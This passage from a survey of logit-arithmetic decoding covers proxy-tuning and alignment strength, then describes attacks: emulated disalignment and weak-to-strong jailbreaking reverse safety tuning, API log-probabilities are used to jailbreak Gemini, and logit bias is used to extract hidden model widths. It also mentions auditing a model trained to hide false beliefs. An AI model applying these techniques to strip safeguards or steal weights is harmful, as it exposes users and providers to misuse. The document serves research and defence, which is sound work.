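The contrast between the expert and the anti-expert reduced toxicity more than the non-toxic training examples did. When the non-toxic expert wrote the text alone, the toxicity rate was still 46.4%. Subtracting only the anti-expert lowered it to 19.1% but made the text much less fluent. About 650 comments, or three minutes of training, were enough to match the best rival method. Human raters judged the steered text as fluent as GPT-2's own.

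The same rule can change tone. When one model was tuned on positive film reviews and the other on negative ones, the share of positive continuations rose from 50% to 94% for neutral prompts, and from 0% to 36% for prompts that had led only to negative text. Liu, Sap and colleagues acknowledged that a method for reducing toxicity could also generate hateful text automatically. The next section covers such reversals.

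The two models can differ in size instead of tuning. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) subtracts the log-probabilities of an "amateur" model with 125 million parameters from those of a model with 13 billion. Small models repeat themselves and drift off topic more than large ones do, so the subtraction penalises those faults. Human evaluators preferred the resulting text for coherence 2.6 times as often as text from nucleus sampling.

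Choosing tokens by the difference alone can favor very unlikely ones, because the difference doesn't reflect how likely a token is overall. In one example from Li and colleagues, the large model gave the nonsensical token "NetMessage" a probability of three in a billion. The small model gave it a far lower probability, so "NetMessage" had the highest difference of all, 10.6. The difference can also undervalue a correct token when both models are confident in it. After "unic", both gave the ending of "unicorn" a probability near 0.99, so the difference was almost zero. Li and colleagues solved both problems with a plausibility filter, which keeps only tokens with at least a tenth of the probability of the large model's top choice. This removes "NetMessage", and the ending of "unicorn" may be the only candidate left. DExperts similarly discards the base model's unlikely tokens before adding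 the difference.

### Tuning a large model by proxy

Contrastive decoding isolates what a larger model gained from its size, and DExperts isolates what a model gained from tuning. Mitchell and colleagues combined the two ideas in emulated fine-tuning, which estimates how a large model would write after tuning. For Llama 2, they took the 70-billion-parameter base model and added the difference between the 7-billion-parameter chat model and its base.

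One example is the question of where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small base model gives high probability to his birth year as well as to two cities. The small chat model favours cities over the year, but it does not favour the correct city. The difference between the two small models therefore favours cities, and the large base model supplies the correct one.

The researchers tested the method on the Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon families, using 256 conversational prompts and 256 questions from a forum where people ask for simple explanations. GPT-4 scored the replies. The combination closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between the small tuned model and the large tuned model, but less of the gap in helpfulness. When the researchers reversed the sizes, adding a large model's tuning to a small base, helpfulness improved more than accuracy. This fits the view that models gain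 most of their knowledge in the first stage of training, while the second mostly shapes their style of responding. The accuracy scores are rough, because GPT-4 and human annotators agreed only 61% of the time on whether a reply contained an error. When the researchers checked 30 of the disagreements, however, they sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them.

Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, used the same formula on standard benchmarks and called it proxy-tuning. They steered the 13- and 70-billion Llama 2 base models with the 7-billion pair. The results for the larger model, in percent, were:

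| Test | 7B tuned | 70B untuned | 70B steered | 70B tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions, win rate | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| School mathematics, correct | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| Hateful prompts, toxic replies (lower is better) | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Misleading questions, multiple choice, correct | 55.9 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| Misleading questions, open answers, true and informative | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 |

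On average, steering closed 88.1% of the gap between the untuned and tuned 70-billion-parameter models, and 91.1% of the gap at 13 billion. These averages overstate what steering adds, because they are measured from an untuned model that often fails to address the question. By the same measure, the 7-billion chat model alone would close about 76% of the 70-billion gap. Measured from the small tuned model, as Mitchell and colleagues did, the steered model covers about 70% of the remaining distance on open-ended instructions, 31% on mathematics and 27% on multiple-choice questions. The steered model avoided toxic text as well as the small tuned model did, but it lacked much of the tuned 70-billion model's extra skill at mathematics.

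Proxy-tuning did even better than direct tuning on open-ended answers to misleading questions. The steered 70-billion-parameter model's answers were true 92.3% of the time, compared with 85.8% for the tuned one. Liu, Han and colleagues suggest that leaving the model's original weights unchanged may preserve knowledge that retraining damages. Raising the steering weight to 2 kept making answers more truthful, but the share of informative answers peaked at a weight of 0.4, perhaps because stronger steering made the model decline more questions.

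The method also worked with small models tuned for one task. On trivia and mathematics, it closed an average of 86.9% of the gap at 70 billion parameters. The mathematics examples ended each solution with four hash symbols and the answer, a format that appeared only in the small model's tuning data. More than 99.7% of the steered models' solutions followed it, so a small model can make even very unlikely tokens the most likely. On programming, the large model added little. A 7-billion-parameter code model solved 68.9% of the problems in one test by itself, compared with 65.7% for the 13-billion model that it steered and 70.7% for the 70-billion one. Tuning the 70-billion model directly raised its score to 89.2%.

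Most of the changes concerned style and reasoning. In the mathematics solutions, steering raised the probability of the chosen token by an average of 0.131 to the left of an equals sign, where the model sets up the calculation, and by 0.056 to the right, where only one answer is correct. On the misleading questions, the largest increases included words from phrases such as "There is no scientific" and "I cannot provide". Lin and colleagues found similar kinds of tokens when they compared base and aligned models directly.

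### Adjusting the strength of alignment

If a large model already has a tuned version, no small models are needed. The decoder can take the difference between the two large models and vary its weight. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, call this DeRa:

steered logit = untuned logit + a × (tuned logit − untuned logit)

Multiplying the log-ratio by 0 gives the untuned model, and multiplying it by 1 gives the tuned one. Values between 0 and 1 weaken the tuning, and values above 1 exaggerate it. For complete replies, the solution in the previous section implies that if training used a reward weight of w, multiplying the log-ratio by a gives exactly the model that training with a reward weight of a·w would have produced. With the three replies, doubling the log-ratios changes the probabilities from 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53 to 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80, the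 same as raising the reward weight to 2 gave earlier.

A developer can therefore try many strengths of alignment after a single training run. Liu, Guo and colleagues tested this on a model that summarises forum posts. They compared DeRa at weights from 0.5 to 10 with models retrained at the corresponding settings, using another language model to judge summaries of 1,000 posts. The results generally agreed well, even at weights above 1. Both showed that the original training had kept the model too close to its starting point.

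Setting the weight on the difference too high ruins the text. In another test, a model had to rewrite arguments for and against a policy without adding anything. At a weight of 0.011 it invented claims, and at 2 it rewrote the arguments more faithfully. At 5 it copied them word for word and inserted stray fragments. A larger weight magnifies the errors in the difference along with its useful part. This is the over-optimisation described in the previous section, with a log-ratio in place of a reward model.

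Developers can also combine several differences. Mitchell and colleagues mixed the implicit rewards of two small models, one tuned only for helpfulness and the other only for harmlessness, which let them choose the balance for each reply without retraining. Adding a 70-billion-parameter base model improved the whole range of trade-offs. In *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) take a weighted average of the logits of several tuned models. With helpfulness, harmlessness and humour weighted equally, the overall reward was 12.8% higher than that of a single model made by averaging the three models' parameters.

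### Choosing by the difference alone

The most recent form of the idea, *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026), starts from a weakness of the standard solution. Even a perfectly tuned model can give the worse of two replies a higher probability. Suppose the original model gives a poor reply a probability of 0.9 and a good one 0.1, with rewards of 0 and 1. At a reward weight of 1, tuning changes the probabilities to about 0.77 and 0.23. The poor reply is still more likely because its original probability was so much higher.

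Their decoder therefore ignores the original preference and picks the token with the largest log-ratio between the tuned model and its untuned version. This amounts to DeRa with an unlimited weight, which would normally produce nonsense. The plausibility filter from contrastive decoding prevents that by admitting only tokens at least a tenth as probable as the tuned model's most probable token. The same threshold worked for all six preference datasets and all four models in the main tests.

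The tuned models had been trained on pairs of better and worse replies using direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model. On two open models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, GPT-4 rated alignment-aware decoding above greedy decoding of the same tuned model in 71.5% and 75.2% of comparisons. Human raters preferred it to greedy decoding in 58.7% of comparisons with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, while GPT-4 rated it higher in 76% for a Llama of that size trained on the same data. With one very small model, GPT-4 rated greedy decoding higher. Berdoz and colleagues also report mixed results for models tuned by reinforcement learning against an external reward model. They restrict their main claim to models trained by direct preference optimisation, whose log-ratios are a better guide to the reward.

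### What limits the method

The models must share a vocabulary, because the decoder adds their scores token by token. If one model treats "unhelpful" as a single token and another splits it in two, their lists of scores cover different tokens. Open model families usually share a vocabulary across sizes, which is why so many experiments use models from a single family. Liu, Han and colleagues note that companies often publish the vocabularies of even their closed models, and that other researchers have developed ways to combine models with different vocabularies.

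The decoder also needs the large model's scores for every token at every step, although a partial list can be enough for some purposes. When Liu, Sap and colleagues steered a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's API returned the 100 likeliest tokens. Choosing among those reduced the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 51.5% to 11.1%. Three years later, Liu, Han and colleagues could get only the top five tokens for GPT-3.5, and the API would not continue a partial reply. They could therefore steer only a single token, so they used multiple-choice questions about recent news. They raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5% with a pair of small models, one of them trained further on articles retrieved for those questions. They encouraged companies to share output probabilities so that customers could adapt models without seeing the weights.

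A customer who can set a logit bias but can't read the distribution might try to imitate the difference with a fixed list of additions, but the right addition depends on the text so far. For example, "Dear" suits the start of a letter but rarely the middle of a sentence. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) proves a lower bound on the reward gained from such a list. The bound subtracts a penalty proportional to how badly the list fits different contexts and to the square root of the text's length, so a text four times as long doubles the penalty.

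Running three models takes more computation than running one, though the small ones may add little. Computation grows roughly with the number of parameters, so two 7-billion-parameter models add about 20% to the work of a 70-billion model but more than double that of a 13-billion one. Mitchell and colleagues made up the lost time by letting the small tuned model draft blocks of tokens, which the other two then checked in a single pass. On the forum questions, this raised the speed from 6.1 to 15.1 tokens a second with identical output, compared with 9.3 for the tuned 70-billion model alone. Drafting works because the combined predictions rarely differ greatly from those of the small tuned model. DeRa has no small models, so it doubles both the time and the memory.

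The last limit is that choosing one token at a time only approximates the exact solution. The exact solution divides once by Z, the total over whole replies. A decoder divides at every step by a total over the possible next tokens, which loses information about where each token leads. Suppose all three models give "Dear" and "Hello" a probability of 0.5 each, and agree on everything that follows "Hello". After "Dear", the large model and the small tuned model both give a warm sentence 0.9 and a cold one 0.1, while the small untuned model gives each 0.5. The ratio between the small models is then 1.8 for the warm sentence and 0.2 for the cold one. Multiplying the large model's probabilities by these ratios gives 1.62 and 0.02, a total of 1.64. The exact solution weights "Dear" by this total and "Hello" by 1, so it chooses "Dear" 62% of the time. The token-by-token decoder chooses the first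 word before it computes the total, so it leaves "Dear" at 50%.

The error comes from applying the difference to another model or changing its weight. If the small untuned model took the large model's place and the weight were 1, every one of these totals would be exactly 1 and there would be no error. In practice the error may be modest. *PoEM* (2026), which combines existing models to predict the results of reinforcement learning, gives an exact correction, which multiplies each reply's probability by the product of its token totals and divides by Z. Applying the correction to 96-token replies hardly changed the reward, and in all six settings tested, the corrected whole-reply version was further from the real trained model than the token-by-token version was. DeRa's close match with retrained models also suggests that the error is modest. Neither test covers very long replies, where small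 errors can accumulate over more tokens.

### Reading the difference instead of applying it

An auditor can also use the difference between two models to find out what the tuning was for. A model tuned on documents about baking, for example, may give "cake" a slightly higher logit even in text about something else. *Diff Mining* runs a base model and its tuned version over ordinary web text and subtracts the base model's logits from the tuned model's at each position. It lists the 100 tokens with the largest increases at each position, then counts how many lists each token appears on. A thousand passages with 30 positions each are usually enough.

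The hardest test used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had trained on 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then trained to hide them. *Diff Mining* found tokens related to at least a third of these beliefs. "Chocolate" ranked high, which matched the belief that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish. "Kotlin", a programming language, matched another belief. The choice of text affected which tokens ranked high. Spanish or multilingual passages brought out words for colours, which matched a belief about replies in Spanish.

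A third is a generous count, because the researchers already had the list of beliefs when they matched tokens to it. "Chocolate" is a useful clue, but an auditor without that list would learn very little from a word like "math". In a separate test without such hindsight, an AI agent investigating what a model had been tuned on scored higher with the token list than without it, even when the tuning data contained twice as much unrelated text as relevant text.

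Auditors can also apply an amplified difference so that a tuned model shows rare behaviour more often. However, steering strongly enough to bring out an unlikely token may also make the text incoherent, a problem DeRa has at high weights. *Diff Mining* avoids this because it generates no text, so it can detect changes too small to affect what the model writes. It still needs both models' logits, which an outsider can compute for open-weight models but has to request from the developer of a closed model.

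## What happens when the steering is reversed

A decoder that favours tokens with a high implicit reward can just as easily favour those with a low one, so whoever runs it can use the difference between an aligned model and its base model to make text either safer or more harmful.

Shi and colleagues tested a reversal of their own multi-objective decoding method, combining one model tuned for better answers with another tuned for safer ones. As they made the safer model's weight more negative, a harmlessness score fell from −8.26 to −14.88, while the helpfulness score rose from 7.28 to 8.68 before dropping back to 7.49. They pointed out that this doesn't require training an unsafe model, because a model tuned for a reward has also learned its opposite. In their impact statement, they warn that misuse could produce harmful or offensive text, but call this "not directly related to our research".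 That is hard to accept, since they present the reversal as evidence of how steerable the method is.

### Emulated disalignment

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Emulated Disalignment*, measured how much harmful text reversing the steering can produce. For each of four families of open models with about 7 billion parameters, they used one version from before safety training and one from after. They drew 200 harmless and 200 harmful user queries from each of three collections. They evaluated the replies with OpenAI's moderation tool, which took only the reply as input, and Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard, which also took the query.

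Four families, three collections, two kinds of query and two judges make 48 comparisons. Reversed steering had the highest harmful-response rate in 43 of them. The averages for each family, in percent, were:

| Family | Aligned model, told to misbehave | Base model, told to misbehave | Steering with the base model alone | Reversed steering with both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 | 5.5 | 19.5 | 26.4 | 32.0 |
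| Llama-2 | 2.1 | 21.3 | 28.0 | 37.0 |
| Mistral | 11.1 | 15.3 | 16.9 | 27.0 |
| Alpaca | 9.0 | 27.4 | 47.5 | 57.6 |

The method needs no training, but the two models must share a vocabulary and expose their probabilities for every token, which in practice means open weights.

Later attacks required different access to the model. *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025; first circulated in 2024) found that two small models can steer a much larger one past its refusals if the attacker has the large model's output probabilities. *JULI* (Wang, Hu and Wagner, 2025) found that the top five log-probabilities from a commercial API can be enough to draw harmful replies from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Jailbreaking LLMs via Calibration* (Lu, Guo and Kong, 2026) showed that OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b is still vulnerable to an attacker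 who has its full output probabilities and a small unaligned model with the same vocabulary.

### What the judges count

All of these results depend on the accuracy of automatic judges, which can disagree widely. In Zhou and colleagues' data, the moderation tool flagged 35.5% of the reversed Llama-2 replies to harmful queries from one collection, while Llama Guard flagged 60.2% of them. Reversed steering lost five comparisons in total, all among the twelve that used harmful queries with the moderation tool as judge.

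The averages also combine replies to harmful and harmless queries. For Llama-2, reversed steering raised the average rate from the base model's 32.1% to 45.8% on harmful queries and from 10.6% to 28.3% on harmless ones, so more than half of the overall increase came from harmless queries. Zhou and colleagues explain that a model told to misbehave tends to open with something harmful and then continue that way. An abusive answer to a harmless question is a product fault, but it doesn't help anyone commit a crime.

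Mu (2026) points out in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that moderation classifiers estimate whether a text contains harmful content, rather than whether it fulfils a harmful request. A reply can be full of insults without answering the request, or give dangerous instructions in neutral language. Many early studies used an even cruder test and counted as successful any reply that didn't open with a stock refusal phrase. Zhao and colleagues used a test of this kind for the success rate of over 99% they reported on two sets of harmful requests, although they also had GPT-4, a reward model and human raters grade the replies.

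Mu compared six newer judges with human labels. The best matched the human labels on 92.3% of 400 replies but wrongly flagged 5.8% of failed attacks as successes, so an attack that never worked would still appear to succeed about 6% of the time. On a harder set of 330 replies without any refusals, one widely used judge matched the human labels 85.5% of the time, but only 64.7% of the replies it flagged were real successes. Judges that break the question into parts, or that score how specific and convincing a reply is, did better than most judges that give a single overall verdict. Mu did not test either of the judges that Zhou and colleagues used.

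A judge's errors matter most when real successes are rare. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) tested an attack that makes millions of attempts, and people labelled 500 replies from a small open model to check two judges. Only 14% of the replies flagged by one judge, Granite, were harmful, against 79% for the other, HarmBench. But Granite caught 85% of the harmful replies that at least one of the two had flagged, while HarmBench caught 30%. People also found harm in 3 of 96 replies that both judges had passed. The judges had passed 3.8 million replies in all, so they probably missed more harmful ones than they caught. The reported rate can therefore be too low as well as too high.

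Wang, Hu and Wagner checked their own measure in the same way. Two of them rated 120 replies by hand, and their average was 1.48, compared with 2.88 on the harm score that many papers use. Some of that gap may come from the scales, because a plain refusal gets about 1 on the usual score and about 0 on a stricter one that they designed to reward informative answers. But the scales can't explain all of it, since one rival attack on a Llama 3 model scored 2.87 on the usual measure and 0.87 on the stricter one, a drop of 2 points. Replies that merely agreed to help or that contained gibberish often got high marks on the usual score. *JULI*'s own attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.19 on the usual measure and 3.19 on the stricter one, so that result seems to hold under the stricter measure.

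These weaknesses make it risky to compare rates from different papers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that language-model judges become unreliable when the attack, the model or the data differ from what they were validated on, as is clearly the case with text from an altered decoder. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many claims about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on measurements that aren't comparable. For example, the base version of Llama-2-7B produced harmful replies to 68.6% of instructions in Qi and colleagues' test but averaged 21.3% here, mostly because the queries, prompts and judges were different. Comparisons within one study are safer, and in all four families reversed steering produces more flagged text than the base model does.

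### Whether the replies are any use

A model that complies with a request can still give a wrong answer. Few people can judge whether instructions for something dangerous would work, so Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, used harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics. They made models refuse these questions, used attacks to get past the refusals, and checked the answers. The "tax" is the share of the original accuracy that the model loses on the questions it does answer. It varied greatly between attacks that were about equally good at defeating refusals. Some attacks caused almost no loss of accuracy, while one that rewrites the question cut accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%.

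Lu and colleagues applied the same check to reversed steering, which that study didn't test. They steered a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that other researchers had trained to refuse mathematics. The steered model solved 55% of medium-difficulty competition problems, compared with 52% for the same model without the trained refusal and 37% for the small model that helped to steer it. On the hardest problems, the figures were 19%, 22% and 10%. The steered model was therefore using the large model's ability and not just repeating the small model's answers.

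This is the best evidence that steered replies can be as good as the model's normal ones. An important limit is that the researchers who built the test had added the refusal to a finished model by light retraining. A developer's own safety training is more extensive and might be harder to undo cleanly. Still, evidence from prompt attacks suggests that developers shouldn't count on poor answers to protect against misuse. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that such attacks reduced the benchmark performance of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 by an average of 33.1%, but that of the much stronger Opus 4.6 by only 7.7%.

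Zhou and colleagues didn't check whether the models' replies were correct. Their models were small and their query collections covered toxic chat as well as dangerous requests, so the 37.0% is a poor measure of practical help with a crime. It shows that the steering removed the model's tendency to refuse, which is necessary for such help but far from sufficient.

### What the base model already offered

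Anyone who can run this reversal already has the base model, which never learned to refuse. The fair comparison for Llama-2 is therefore between the reversal's 37.0% and the base model's 21.3%, not the aligned model's 2.1%. Steering with the base model alone reached 28.0%, so only 9 of the 15.7 extra points required the aligned model. On harmful queries alone, adding the aligned model raised the rate from 38.4% to 45.8%. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that base models are strong baselines for harmful text, and they present their method as a way to make them more harmful, which goes beyond getting past an aligned model's refusals.

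A user who prompts the base model more skilfully might close the remaining gap. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) report in *Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning* that base models given well-chosen examples can produce output as risky as that of models retrained for malicious purposes, and that this takes neither training nor specialist knowledge. If so, a patient attacker gains little from also using the aligned model.

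The same question arises for the result on gpt-oss-120b. The successful version of the attack produced answers to harmful requests at the same rate as the small unaligned model did by itself, so an attacker who wanted only an answer could have asked the small model. Any gain would be in the quality of the answers, which a success rate doesn't measure. Zhao and colleagues found that steered large models gave significantly more harmful replies than the small models steering them, and the mathematics results point the same way. Answer quality may be the main reason to worry about this attack on a capable large model.

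Nikolić and colleagues cite a 2024 argument by Kapoor and others that it is often unclear whether an attacker could have found the same help elsewhere, for instance through an internet search. None of the reversal studies described here compares the model's replies with internet search results.

### Newer models

The models in Zhou and colleagues' main tests date from 2023, and developers have improved safety training since. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 116 jailbreak attacks and tested two small recent models. They conclude that newer models often resist plain harmful requests better than older ones did, but that this doesn't make them robust to deliberate attacks. Their tests used altered prompts, so the results are only indirect evidence about altered probabilities.

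*JULI* retested emulated disalignment on several small models. By its stricter score, the method reached 1.84 on the aligned Llama-2 and about 3.0 on two Llama 3 models, so the newer family was no safer. The method failed on a small Qwen 2.5 model, making it less harmful than it was without an attack (0.60, compared with 2.14). On a Llama 3 model with an additional defence that stopped most rival attacks, emulated disalignment still scored 3.36. That makes sense, because the method starts from the base model's probabilities, which a defence built into the aligned version doesn't change.

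Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can train them to consider safety rules in those steps. Lu and colleagues describe gpt-oss-120b as having this kind of training, and it resisted the attack better. One version still worked, but the others, including the approach from 2024, succeeded less than 30% of the time. On an ordinary Llama 3.3 model with 70 billion parameters, the successful version had a much smaller advantage over the others. Newer safety training therefore seems to stop some forms of reversal but not all. Gemini 2.5 Pro also reasons before answering, and *JULI*'s attack scored higher on it than on the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, 3.19 against 1.74 on the stricter measure. Wang, Hu and Wagner suggest that a more knowledgeable model can reveal more. Two reasoning models from 2025 are a small sample, but they show that the problem did not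 end with the models of 2023.

### The argument against open release

Meta's researchers wrote in their Llama 2 paper that open release, done safely, would benefit society overall. In response, Zhou and colleagues argue from their results that publishing a strong base model together with its aligned version gives attackers the means to reverse the alignment, and they call for reconsidering open access even to models with safety training. They also claim that the more effort a developer puts into making a model safe, the more harm reversing the alignment can do.

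They tested that claim on models they had aligned to different degrees, using a reward model trained to score safety. Up to a point, safer aligned models became more harmful when reversed, even more harmful than models retrained directly for harm. The pattern broke down with the most strongly aligned models. Their reversed versions tended to give brief replies with limited potential for harm, and retraining produced far more harmful models. Even where the claim holds, it would be a poor reason to align models less, since most users never change how the model decodes and benefit from the refusals.

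The base model is a stronger reason to reconsider release than the reversal is. Once a developer publishes a base model, people can get harmful text from it even without an aligned model, and the reversal adds a moderate amount. A developer could publish only the aligned version, which would deny attackers one of the two models that emulated disalignment needs. But attackers can get an unaligned model in other ways. Lu and colleagues used a small one that someone else had already stripped of its refusals and published, and they note that small models take few resources to retrain. An attacker with the weights can also retrain the released model itself, a threat that OpenAI tested before it published gpt-oss.

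These objections weaken the claim that safety training makes an open model more dangerous, but they don't make open release safer. If refusals are so easy to remove, a developer who publishes weights should judge the model as if it had none, based on the information it can provide and how much that adds to what is already available from other models and sources. A weak model may add almost nothing, so results on 7-billion-parameter models can't settle whether to release a far more capable one.

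In 2024, some providers of closed models showed customers the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens, and Zhou and colleagues left open whether even this limited view would be enough to undo a model's safety training. *JULI*'s result on Gemini the following year indicates that it can be enough.

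## The 2024 leaks from log-probabilities in commercial APIs

Log-probabilities can also reveal facts about the model itself. In March 2024, two groups independently showed that ordinary API customers could measure parts of models whose designs the providers kept secret. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, found the exact width of five OpenAI models and recovered the whole final layer of two. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, estimated the width of one OpenAI model and argued that customers benefit from the leak. OpenAI had withheld GPT-4's size a year earlier, citing competition and safety.

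### Why the outputs reveal a model's width

A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens computes a logit for each token from a much shorter list of numbers, the hidden vector. Its length, often a few thousand, is the model's width. The final layer has a row of weights for each token, and the model computes that token's logit by multiplying each number in the hidden vector by the matching weight and adding up the results.

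Suppose a model has a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden width of two. The table gives each token's weights and its logits for three prompts, with each prompt's hidden vector in brackets.

| Token | Weights | Prompt A (2, 1) | Prompt B (0, 3) | Prompt C (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "tea" | 1, 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| "coffee" | 0, 1 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| "water" | 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| "soup" | 1, −1 | 1 | −3 | 2 |

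The logit of "water" is always the sum of those of "tea" and "coffee", and the logit of "soup" is always their difference. No prompt can give "tea" a logit of 1 and the other three words logits of 0, because "water" would then have a logit of 1. If we treat each list of four logits as a point in four-dimensional space, every point the model can produce lies on a flat two-dimensional surface.

Someone who has never seen the weights can work out the width from the logits. The lists for prompts A and B are independent, because neither is a multiple of the other. The list for prompt C is half of A's minus half of B's, so it adds nothing new, and neither would any later list. The width is two because there are two independent lists.

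We can put the logits for many prompts side by side as the columns of a matrix Q. This matrix equals W × H, where W holds the final layer's weights and H holds one hidden vector per prompt. The rank of Q, the number of linearly independent columns, can't exceed the model's width. It equals the width unless W or H is degenerate, which Carlini and colleagues consider very unlikely. The same argument works for log-probabilities once we subtract each list's average, which removes the constant by which they differ from the logits.

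Computers round numbers, so in practice later lists never fit perfectly. Both groups therefore measured how much each independent direction contributed to the outputs and looked for the point where the contributions dropped almost to zero. Carlini and colleagues tried this on six open models and came within one dimension of the true width for five of them. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of 768, and inspection showed that the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

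The calculation needs log-probabilities for at least as many tokens as the model has hidden dimensions, and OpenAI's API returned only the top five. But OpenAI and Google also offered logit bias, and a customer who combined it with the returned log-probabilities could work out the missing values.

### What the two groups recovered

The final version of Carlini and colleagues' paper gives separate costs for finding the width and recovering the final layer:

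| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers recovered the final layer only for ada and babbage, to keep the other three models' weights secure. The abstract's "under $20" therefore refers to two small, old models, and its "under $2,000" is an estimate for the cheaper version of gpt-3.5-turbo.

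The recovered weights for ada and babbage had typical errors of 0.0005 and 0.0007, compared with about 0.02 for random weights in the tests on open models. These errors are measured after aligning the recovered weights with the real ones, because we can't tell from the outputs alone which hidden numbers the model uses. In the toy model, we could replace the two hidden numbers with their sum and difference, adjust the weights to match, and get the same logits for every prompt.

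The final layer is also a small part of a model. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, it holds about 131 million weights, or 2% of the total. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the same researchers' blog post of the same title, says the method probably can't be extended to the other layers. Those layers include non-linear steps, and the argument behind the method fails if there is even one.

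Finlayson and colleagues studied a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo in February 2024 and estimated the cost at under $1,000. They collected nearly 6,000 lists and found that the directions' contributions dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and corrupted lists would make the model look wider than it is. They inferred that the model has about 7 billion active parameters, like other models of that width. The guess is reasonable, but about 500 lists would have to be corrupted to explain the gap, and OpenAI hasn't published the model's width.

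### Disclosure and repairs

Carlini and colleagues got OpenAI's permission before testing its models and deleted the data afterwards. According to their blog post, they thought of the method in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on commercial APIs. In December they notified every provider they knew to be vulnerable, and several that weren't. After the usual 90-day disclosure period, Google changed its API, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so it wasn't vulnerable.

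Both companies limited requests that combined log-probabilities with logit bias. OpenAI's customers worked out the details themselves. In a thread on the company's developer forum, *Logit_bias does not work now*, one customer reported that a bias still affected which tokens the model chose but no longer changed the returned log-probabilities. OpenAI had separated write access (the bias) from read access (the log-probabilities). The change broke this customer's harmless practice of using large biases to make the returned list cover only certain tokens. A user in another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, noticed that the API now returned up to 20 log-probabilities instead of five.

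The two papers considered several other defences, and most of them take something away from legitimate customers:

| Defence | Effect on the leak | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Remove logit bias | Stops the 2024 methods | Customers lose a way to control word choice and imitate fine-tuning |
| Offer a list of banned tokens instead | Stops the 2024 methods | Customers can exclude words but not favour them |
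| Forbid log-probabilities and logit bias in the same request | Makes the measurement about ten times as expensive | Customers lose uses that need both |
| Remove log-probabilities but keep logit bias | Makes it slower and more expensive | Customers lose confidence scores |
| Add noise to the logits | Stops it if there is enough noise | The model may become less useful |
| Limit logit-bias requests for each prompt | Keeps outsiders from collecting enough values | The provider has to track all users' requests together, which risks their privacy |
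| Change the model's architecture | Removes the cause | The provider has to train a new model or add a very large layer |

Carlini and colleagues also suggest that providers hide a model's width by padding its final layer with extra dimensions that carry faint noise. This made GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024 instead of 768.

Finlayson and colleagues considered hiding log-probabilities alone insufficient in theory. They estimated that, for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, it would raise the cost of mapping the whole output surface from $410–$2,724 to about $16,000. But once someone published the map, everyone else could recover full outputs for far less. They expected removing logit bias to work, but thought it could make the API much less useful.

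Removing logit bias doesn't completely hide a model's width. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated it using only the log-probability of each token that the API returned. On 32 open models with up to 30 billion parameters, the estimates were off by 23% on average and exactly right for four. The method used 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the 2024 one, typically about 400 billion per model. That would cost about $1.2 million at $3 per million input tokens, the GPT-4.1 price given in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025). Few competitors would pay that much for such a rough estimate, so removing logit bias still works reasonably well as a defence.

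Ellis and colleagues also estimated the number of layers and parameters from the model's response time. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, their estimates were off by about 53% on average when they had an accurate width. Changes to log-probabilities can't prevent this kind of estimation, but Ellis and colleagues haven't tested it across varied commercial servers.

### The same leak as a tool for customers

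Customers usually have to trust that a provider is running the model it advertises. Finlayson and colleagues argue that the leak lets customers check this, and that its benefits outweigh the harm to providers.

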